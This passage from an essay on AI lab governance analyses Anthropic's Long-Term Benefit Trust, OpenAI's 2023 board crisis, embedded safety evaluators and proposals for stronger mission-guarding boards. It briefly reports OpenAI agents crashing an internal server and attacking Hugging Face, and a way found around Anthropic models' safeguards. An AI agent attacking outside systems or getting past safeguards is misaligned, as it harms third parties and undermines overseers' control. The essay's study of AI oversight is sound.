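| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Any four of the founders can decide how their joint share votes. If no majority agrees, its votes follow the split among the Class A shares. Even if every other shareholder voted against them, the founders would win 50.1 percent to 49.9. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the prospectus's warning that Class A shareholders will usually have no influence on shareholder decisions or the choice of directors, "regardless of how they vote".

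In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders. The votes probably protect the trust too. But unlike the trustees, the founders have a great deal of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but doing so would not reduce their 50.1 percent of the votes.

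The trust's share has no end date, but the founders' joint share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it for 90 days.

### Choosing the trustees

The trust has five seats, and one was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October, so two of the four trustees had served for less than six months when the company listed.

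*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has no vote on who becomes a trustee, whereas Altman had a vote on who joined OpenAI's board in 2023.

But the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

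### The seat that employees can decide

The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate for one of the trust's four board seats, the "designated" seat, and let Anthropic's employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to choose board nominees, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board.

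Suppose the trustees want to dismiss Dario Amodei, and that this takes four of the seven directors. The three directors elected by shareholders side with him, since the founders control those seats. The trustees then need the votes of all four of the trust's directors. If the designated director refuses, the trustees can try to replace that person, but the committee can put the replacement to an employee vote. If the employees side with Amodei, he keeps his job by four votes to three.

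OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get Altman back, whereas Anthropic's might be able to save their chief executive by voting, without risking their jobs. The rule could also help the trustees. Before dismissing anyone, they would learn from a vote how the staff felt, something OpenAI's directors badly misjudged. Employees who had approved a director might also find that director's decisions easier to accept.

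### Who can change the rules

Anthropic originally let large majorities of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this provision as a failsafe. The original terms also let the company enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. Shareholders may want a less demanding trust, whereas the attorneys general who can enforce OpenAI's commitments represent the public.

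The rules for amending the trust have changed since then. Longterm Wiki records that from November 2025 one route to amendment required 85 percent of the voting power. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the charter in force just before the listing and found no way to override the trustees without their consent, but presumed that the trust agreement, then unpublished, contained one. Mowshowitz (2026) read the October prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

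If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is much safer from investors than from the people who work at Anthropic. At OpenAI, a popular chief executive and nearly all the staff defeated the board, and a similar alliance at Anthropic could have a legal way to defeat the trust.

### The argument that the trust is powerless

In 2024, before most of these details were public, a post on the forum LessWrong called *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders might be able to overrule the trust easily. Anthropic had not published the majorities required to do so, and had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders opposed. A later update quoted a report that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they would not count towards such a majority.

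The prospectus largely resolves the worry about investors, because it confirms that partners like Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares and that the founders can outvote every other shareholder. It gives less evidence that the trust could resist the founders and staff.

The post also raised doubts about whether the trust was using the powers it had. Two trustees with expertise in AI safety, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had left, and the trust had not replaced them by the end of May 2024. (Christiano has since joined OpenAI's safety committee.)

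The trust has also been slow to elect directors. The number it could elect grew in stages, from one of five to three. Longterm Wiki dates the last stage to November 2024, but the trust's second director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, did not join until May 2025. Its first, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by late October.

Kreps's departure left six directors, three elected by the trust and three by shareholders. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing let Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Electing directors is the trust's main power, and by leaving the seat empty for five months, the trustees gave up their majority and much of their influence. They may have had trouble finding someone suitable without business conflicts, and loops presumed that such conflicts were why Kreps had left.

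### What the trustees know and what they can spend

Anthropic must notify the trustees before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. loops presumed that the notice was meant to give the trustees time to stop such a step through the directors they elect. It is unclear whether an ordinary model release would require notice.

A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust could itself block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic says the trust selects directors and advises the board and management. If that is all it can do, the trust has no direct equivalent of the OpenAI safety committee's power to halt a release.

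The trustees' best source of information is probably the board's safety and risk committee. Its members, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both appear to hold seats elected by the trust. Neither has a background in AI research. The METR evaluators who now work inside Anthropic may be another source. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can elect good directors without being researchers, but they need someone who can tell them when management's account of a model is wrong.

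The size of the trust's staff and budget does not appear to be public. At least three of the four trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere. The trust cannot sell its share to pay for experts, whereas OpenAI's charity could hire a large staff by selling a tiny part of its holding.

The trustees' lack of a financial stake also has an advantage, because it gives them less reason to hesitate before supporting a delay. A 10 percent fall in OpenAI's share price would cost its charity billions of dollars, while a similar fall at Anthropic would cost the trust nothing.

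### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Anthropic employs the researchers, earns the revenue and signs the computing contracts. If the company's staff and suppliers refused to cooperate with a new chief executive, the trust could not provide researchers, revenue or computing itself.

Amazon and Google provide computing to Anthropic and own large stakes in it. Zinner puts their holdings after the listing at 14.6 and 13.4 percent. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, those stakes would be worth about $219 billion and $201 billion. Neither company has a vote on directors, but both would lose heavily if a conflict between the trust and management damaged Anthropic.

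Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip designer Broadcom, also bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Five of the seven already sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. Like OpenAI, Anthropic would still have to pay its bills if its board delayed a profitable model.

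Some of the funding contracts also discourage delay. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, based on exhibits to the prospectus. Broadcom's notes can cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

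But Anthropic depends much less on its next funding round than OpenAI did in 2023. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing and generated cash in the first half of 2026. It then raised about $117 billion after fees. The total is about three and a half times the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year after September. After its share purchase, Google had only $10 billion left to provide under its financing agreement, about 4 percent of that total. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, a successor could probably pay the bills for some time if the researchers stayed and the suppliers kept delivering.

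Suppliers can also put pressure on Anthropic without using their shares or contracts. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them for nearly three weeks. Masnick, who writes for the website Techdirt, reported that Amazon had told the government about a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon may have had good safety reasons, but a shareholder with no vote had helped halt two of Anthropic's products, which the trust has not publicly done.

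### Who decides whether to release a dangerous model?

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement that the board make such a decision. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the prospectus shows who can pause a release, but urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Both could be right, because a company can name someone to pause a release without specifying who decides if the chief executive or the board disagrees.

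This uncertainty is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and was the only company to describe in detail a role like a risk executive's. Such an executive could slow a release, but one who reports to the chief executive would need the board's support in a serious disagreement.

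The trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management. It may have changed decisions in private, or the trustees may have agreed with management on everything important. Either way, its ability to win an open dispute is untested. OpenAI's directors had not publicly opposed Altman either before they dismissed him.

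## Proposals to give mission-guarding boards leverage of their own

When OpenAI's directors confronted Altman, they had no staff of their own and no successor or supplier they could count on. Anthropic's trustees might one day be in a similar position. Researchers, lawyers and campaigners have suggested many ways to make boards like these harder to defeat. The labs have mostly tried the proposals that give a board or the public more information, which threaten management the least.

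### A board with its own staff

In *Board 3.0*, the law professors Gilson and Gordon (2019) describe the directors of listed companies as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". They propose giving companies the option of directors who have far more information, more resources and stronger reasons to do the job well. These directors could judge for themselves whether management's strategy was working and, if it was, defend the managers convincingly against activist investors, who buy shares to press for changes. A chief executive might therefore confide in them more readily.

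A charity could give its directors information and resources more easily than motivation. Shares in the company might make them work harder, but would also give them a reason to avoid an expensive delay.

To have useful leverage of its own, OpenAI's charity would need at least a lawyer, a few technical staff and a budget that the company's executives could not cut. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the charity's board has its own lawyers and what money and staff the Safety and Security Committee receives. Directors who sit on the boards of both the charity and the company must take yearly training on their duties to each, which the company's chief compliance officer helps deliver.

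Independent lawyers would have been useful in November 2023. An OpenAI lawyer warned Toner that she would breach her duties unless she resigned. A lawyer working only for the charity could have reminded her that those duties were to its mission. Board staff could have checked Sutskever's second-hand claims, but they would still have needed documents from the company. Any staff on loan from the company would later have had to work for the managers they had investigated.

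### A direct line from employees

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for an anonymous way to report risks to their boards, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.

OpenAI has adopted part of this. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report safety concerns anonymously to the company's compliance team. The team discusses each concern with experts and may pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the Safety and Security Committee. The committee therefore hears about a concern through this route only if company employees choose to pass it on. Staff can also go to outside authorities, including a hotline run by the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI.

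A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to share employees' anonymous reports of catastrophic risks with their directors at least every quarter. Quarterly reports may be too slow in an emergency. OpenAI's agents, for example, crashed an internal server on 4 July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face within two weeks. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so the law does not guarantee that they see the reports.

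A direct line from staff to the board would remove the filter, but someone would still have to check the reports, which OpenAI's directors largely failed to do with Sutskever's memo. Staff also have to believe that reporting is safe, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has probably made that harder to believe.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An outside evaluator who works inside a lab could check management's account of its models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*) and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Altman responded with a similar pledge for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

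Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR staff received workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can make them redact some sensitive information but cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) explains in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

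A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the terms at OpenAI described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
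|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can redact | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
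| Full findings go to the board | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, to the Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI also restricts what these groups can publish in other ways. Apollo cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model, so some of the most important findings might never become public.

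METR will start its work at OpenAI by examining the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work.

Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's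 promise, but welcomed the choice of evaluators because nobody had forced OpenAI to give them access.

### Who sees the full findings?

Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which shows how much a company can redact even without a veto. The evaluators freely shared their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

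Directors can already see a company's secrets, so fear of helping competitors is a poor reason to keep an evaluator's evidence from them. OpenAI has accepted this for Transluce, whose complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee. If OpenAI's executives do not resolve a dispute over access or redactions, Transluce can take it directly to the committee. This is the clearest public example of an evaluator inside a lab reporting to the body that guards the lab's mission. It is less clear whether OpenAI's other three assessors have the same arrangement, or whether METR can show Anthropic's trustees what it cannot publish.

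Letting evaluators report to the board could have been valuable in 2023. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records might have told the directors whether GPT-4 Turbo had really skipped its safety review.

Evaluators are useful to a board only if they are willing to contradict management. There is some evidence that METR is. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. A staff survey provided little information, partly because it was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

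Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its review suggests that those ties do not prevent criticism, but Gyges is right about authority. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic could end METR's access.

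Money creates a similar problem. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there are still no standards for what evaluators inside a lab should see or how they should report. A board that hired evaluators from its own budget could set those rules in the contract, which the company's executives could not cancel.

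A board should also hear results before the public does. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw, but it is no reason to keep directors waiting. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. A committee with a veto can stop a release, which the evaluators cannot do themselves.

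### Money, technology and computing

The OpenAI Foundation could make itself less dependent on OpenAI's share price by selling some of its shares. If it sold $10 billion worth, invested the money elsewhere and spent 4 percent ($400 million) a year, it could pay 400 experts $1 million each. Anthropic's trust has nothing to sell, so the company would have to give it an endowment. At the same rate, $1 billion would provide $40 million a year and cost Anthropic about 0.4 percent of the cash it had after its listing.

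Neither source of income would come close to replacing a lab's revenue or paying for its computing, so the lab, unlike Novo Nordisk, would still need outside investors.

Owning key technology would give a charity more leverage than a modest income would. The Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox web browser, owns the Mozilla trademarks and licenses them to its company. An AI charity could likewise own its lab's code and model weights and license them to the lab and its partners on terms that protected the mission. If OpenAI's charity had done this and refused Microsoft a perpetual licence, Microsoft could still have hired the staff in November 2023, but it would have needed the charity's permission to keep using GPT-4.

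No leading AI lab appears to have tried this. Investors who pay billions to train a model would want assurance that a charity could not take it away. The leverage would also shrink over time, because researchers who left could use what they knew to build a similar model.

Computing contracts could protect a board's decisions too. A supplier could promise not to suspend service or hold back money because the chief executive had changed. A lab could also ask for the right to resell computing it did not need during a safety pause, and a supplier would lose little by agreeing when chips are scarce. But such promises help only to the extent that the lab can enforce them quickly, and a reluctant supplier can find technical reasons for delay.

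The charity could also ask for a veto over very large new contracts, because management's commitments today can leave a later board unable to afford a pause. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action, which include selling major assets but not buying computing. Even with a veto, directors might feel unable to refuse a deal that executives had already negotiated, particularly if new funding depended on it, as it did with SoftBank.

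### Successors, directors and pay

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have a policy for replacing their chief executive in an emergency. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, has no such rule. A mission-guarding board needs a succession plan that would work even if the staff were angry. An insider like Murati would know the lab well but might side with the chief executive. An outsider paid by the board would be less attached to the chief executive, but the researchers might not follow someone they didn't know. A board could prepare one of each and ask both in advance what they would do if most of the staff objected. However, an insider who knows they are next in line has a reason to undermine the chief executive.

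A simpler rule would give the chief executive no vote on new members, as at Anthropic's trust. An outside body, such as a group of universities, could also choose one or two directors. But that body might pick eminent people who know little about AI, and a chief executive could still lobby it to choose a friend.

Retention bonuses could make a mass exit less likely. In the earlier example, an employee with a guaranteed job elsewhere had reason to leave once 20 percent of colleagues had gone. If the company had promised $300,000 in cash to everyone who stayed for a year after a change of chief executive, that threshold would have risen to 80 percent. Paying the bonus to 770 employees would have cost $231 million.

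The company would have to set the money aside in advance, since staff who expect the company to collapse will not trust a promise to pay them later. The payment would also give employees a financial reason to welcome a dismissal, and executives would have to approve a scheme that made their own dismissal easier.

A lab could also ask suppliers not to hire its staff for a year after a change of chief executive. This would have ruled out Microsoft's job offer, though not the one from Salesforce. Such agreements limit employees' freedom and can break US competition law. California law also makes it very hard for a lab to forbid its staff to join a competitor.

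### Agreed grounds and a prepared explanation

When a board appoints a chief executive, the two could agree on conduct that would lead to suspension, such as misreporting the result of a safety review or hiding a financial interest. If the board later acted on one of these grounds, staff could judge its decision by a rule the chief executive had accepted. Market Basket's directors did something similar when they put their requests to Demoulas in writing nine months before suspending him. The board would still have to keep its right to dismiss for other reasons, or the chief executive could treat anything missing from the list as permitted.

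Directors could also adopt a standing policy on how to announce a suspension. It might promise a statement of the general allegation and a 30-day independent investigation like the one Shear offered too late. Lawyers could check in advance which examples the board could safely publish. A standing policy would not reveal whom the board had in mind, whereas a draft about a particular person might leak and give them time to organise.

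### Regulators, golden shares and courts

In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded from their time on OpenAI's board that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called on governments to regulate AI companies. They had a personal reason to blame incentives more than their own lack of preparation. But their argument would hold even if they had prepared well, because a company can often weaken or abandon rules it adopted voluntarily.

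Bank regulators in the United States can remove an executive for serious misconduct. No American regulator appears to have the same power over AI labs. If one did, a board could take its evidence to a regulator that the lab's staff could not pressure by threatening to resign. The regulator would need people who understood AI, and the executives it oversaw would lobby it.

A *golden share* gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, usually without a large financial stake. The US government took one in US Steel in 2025, when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker. A golden share in an AI lab could let a government block changes that would weaken the board. An ordinary shareholding would be less suitable because it would give the government a financial interest in releasing profitable models. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies give the Trump administration a 5 percent stake,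 according to Not For Private Gain. A government could also use its veto against the mission, for example if it wanted fewer limits on military AI.

OpenAI's charity already has some backing from the courts, through its commitments to the two attorneys general. Courts can protect a board's legal rights, but usually not in time, and no court would have ordered OpenAI's researchers to keep working. Market Basket's board waited about seven months after dismissing Demoulas for a ruling in its favour, and it could wait because the stores stayed open.

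### The measures applied to November 2023

The table shows what each measure might have done for OpenAI's directors if it had been in place before they dismissed Altman.

| Measure | Pressure it would have weakened | Who would have had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Board's own staff and lawyers | Reliance on executives for evidence; the legal warning to Toner | The board |
| Direct line from employees | Reliance on Sutskever and Murati | The company |
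| Evaluators who report to the board | Altman's control over information about safety reviews | The company |
| Independent income | Very little during the five days, beyond paying for advisers | Donors or the company |
| Charity-owned technology | Microsoft's ability to carry on without the charity | Microsoft and other investors |
| Protected computing contract | Fear that Microsoft would delay money or computing | Microsoft |
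| Ready successor | The belief that only Altman could run the company | The board and the successor |
| Nominations without the chief executive | The need to act before a narrow majority disappeared | The directors, including Altman |
| Payments for staying | The staff's threat to leave | The company |
| Suppliers' promise not to hire | Microsoft's guaranteed jobs | Microsoft |
| Agreed grounds and a prepared explanation | Talk of a "coup" | The board, and ideally Altman |
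| Regulator with power over executives | The lack of anyone pressing the directors to hold firm | The government |

The measures the board could have arranged alone would have helped most on the first day, before the staff took sides. Measures to counter the strongest pressures, which came from the staff and Microsoft, needed the consent of the company or Microsoft.

OpenAI was probably best placed to ask Microsoft for such terms in January 2023, when ChatGPT had just become a success and Microsoft wanted to invest another $10 billion. But Altman led OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, and the terms would have made him easier to dismiss. A board that wants leverage over its chief executive may therefore have to negotiate for it separately, or refuse to approve a deal without it.

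### A stronger board could do more harm

All these measures help a board prevail in a dispute, whether or not its decision is sound. If OpenAI's directors had been guaranteed computing and staff had been paid to stay, the directors might have removed Altman permanently on evidence they had only partly verified. The staff's revolt was a check on them, even though most employees knew little about the allegations.

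Suppose a justified dismissal does the mission 40 units of good and a mistaken one does it 60 units of harm. Leverage makes both more likely to succeed, so it helps only if more than 60 percent of the dismissals a board attempts are justified. This example leaves out the good a strong board can do without dismissing anyone, since a chief executive who takes the board seriously may behave better. The example is still a good reason to give directors staff and evaluators before giving them power over computing or pay, because better information makes directors right more often.

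A self-electing board is also hard to hold to account, since only a regulator or a court can act against its members. If a chief executive filled the board with allies, the same measures would protect those allies. For instance, they could use a veto over computing contracts against investors who wanted new management.

Temporary powers would limit the damage from a board's mistakes. A board might have the right to pause a release for 30 days, with computing and pay guaranteed, and then need a court, regulator or independent panel to approve an extension. A mistaken pause would delay the release by a month. Temporary powers would suit releases better than dismissals, because a chief executive who returns after a month's suspension may never trust the board again.

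### Would investors and staff accept the terms?

Investors have accepted weak rights at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but this is limited evidence that investors would do so elsewhere. Anthropic's founders have a lot of money at stake alongside other shareholders, and OpenAI's early investors may have assumed that its board would never dismiss a successful chief executive.

Investors who took a board's power seriously might ask for a lower price. At a 10 percent discount, a lab raising $10 billion at a $500 billion valuation would have to sell about 2.2 percent of itself instead of 2 percent. A lab that investors are competing to fund could easily afford that. A lab struggling to raise money, as OpenAI was in 2018, might find no investors.

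Staff paid in equity would share the cost of any discount, and they might prefer a lab whose board was less likely to interfere. Anthropic has recruited many researchers despite its trust, but the trust has never publicly opposed management, so this is weak evidence that researchers would tolerate a board that did. A lab that adopted the strongest measures alone could lose money and staff to competitors. If the law required these measures of every lab, investors and researchers could not avoid them by choosing another lab in the same country.
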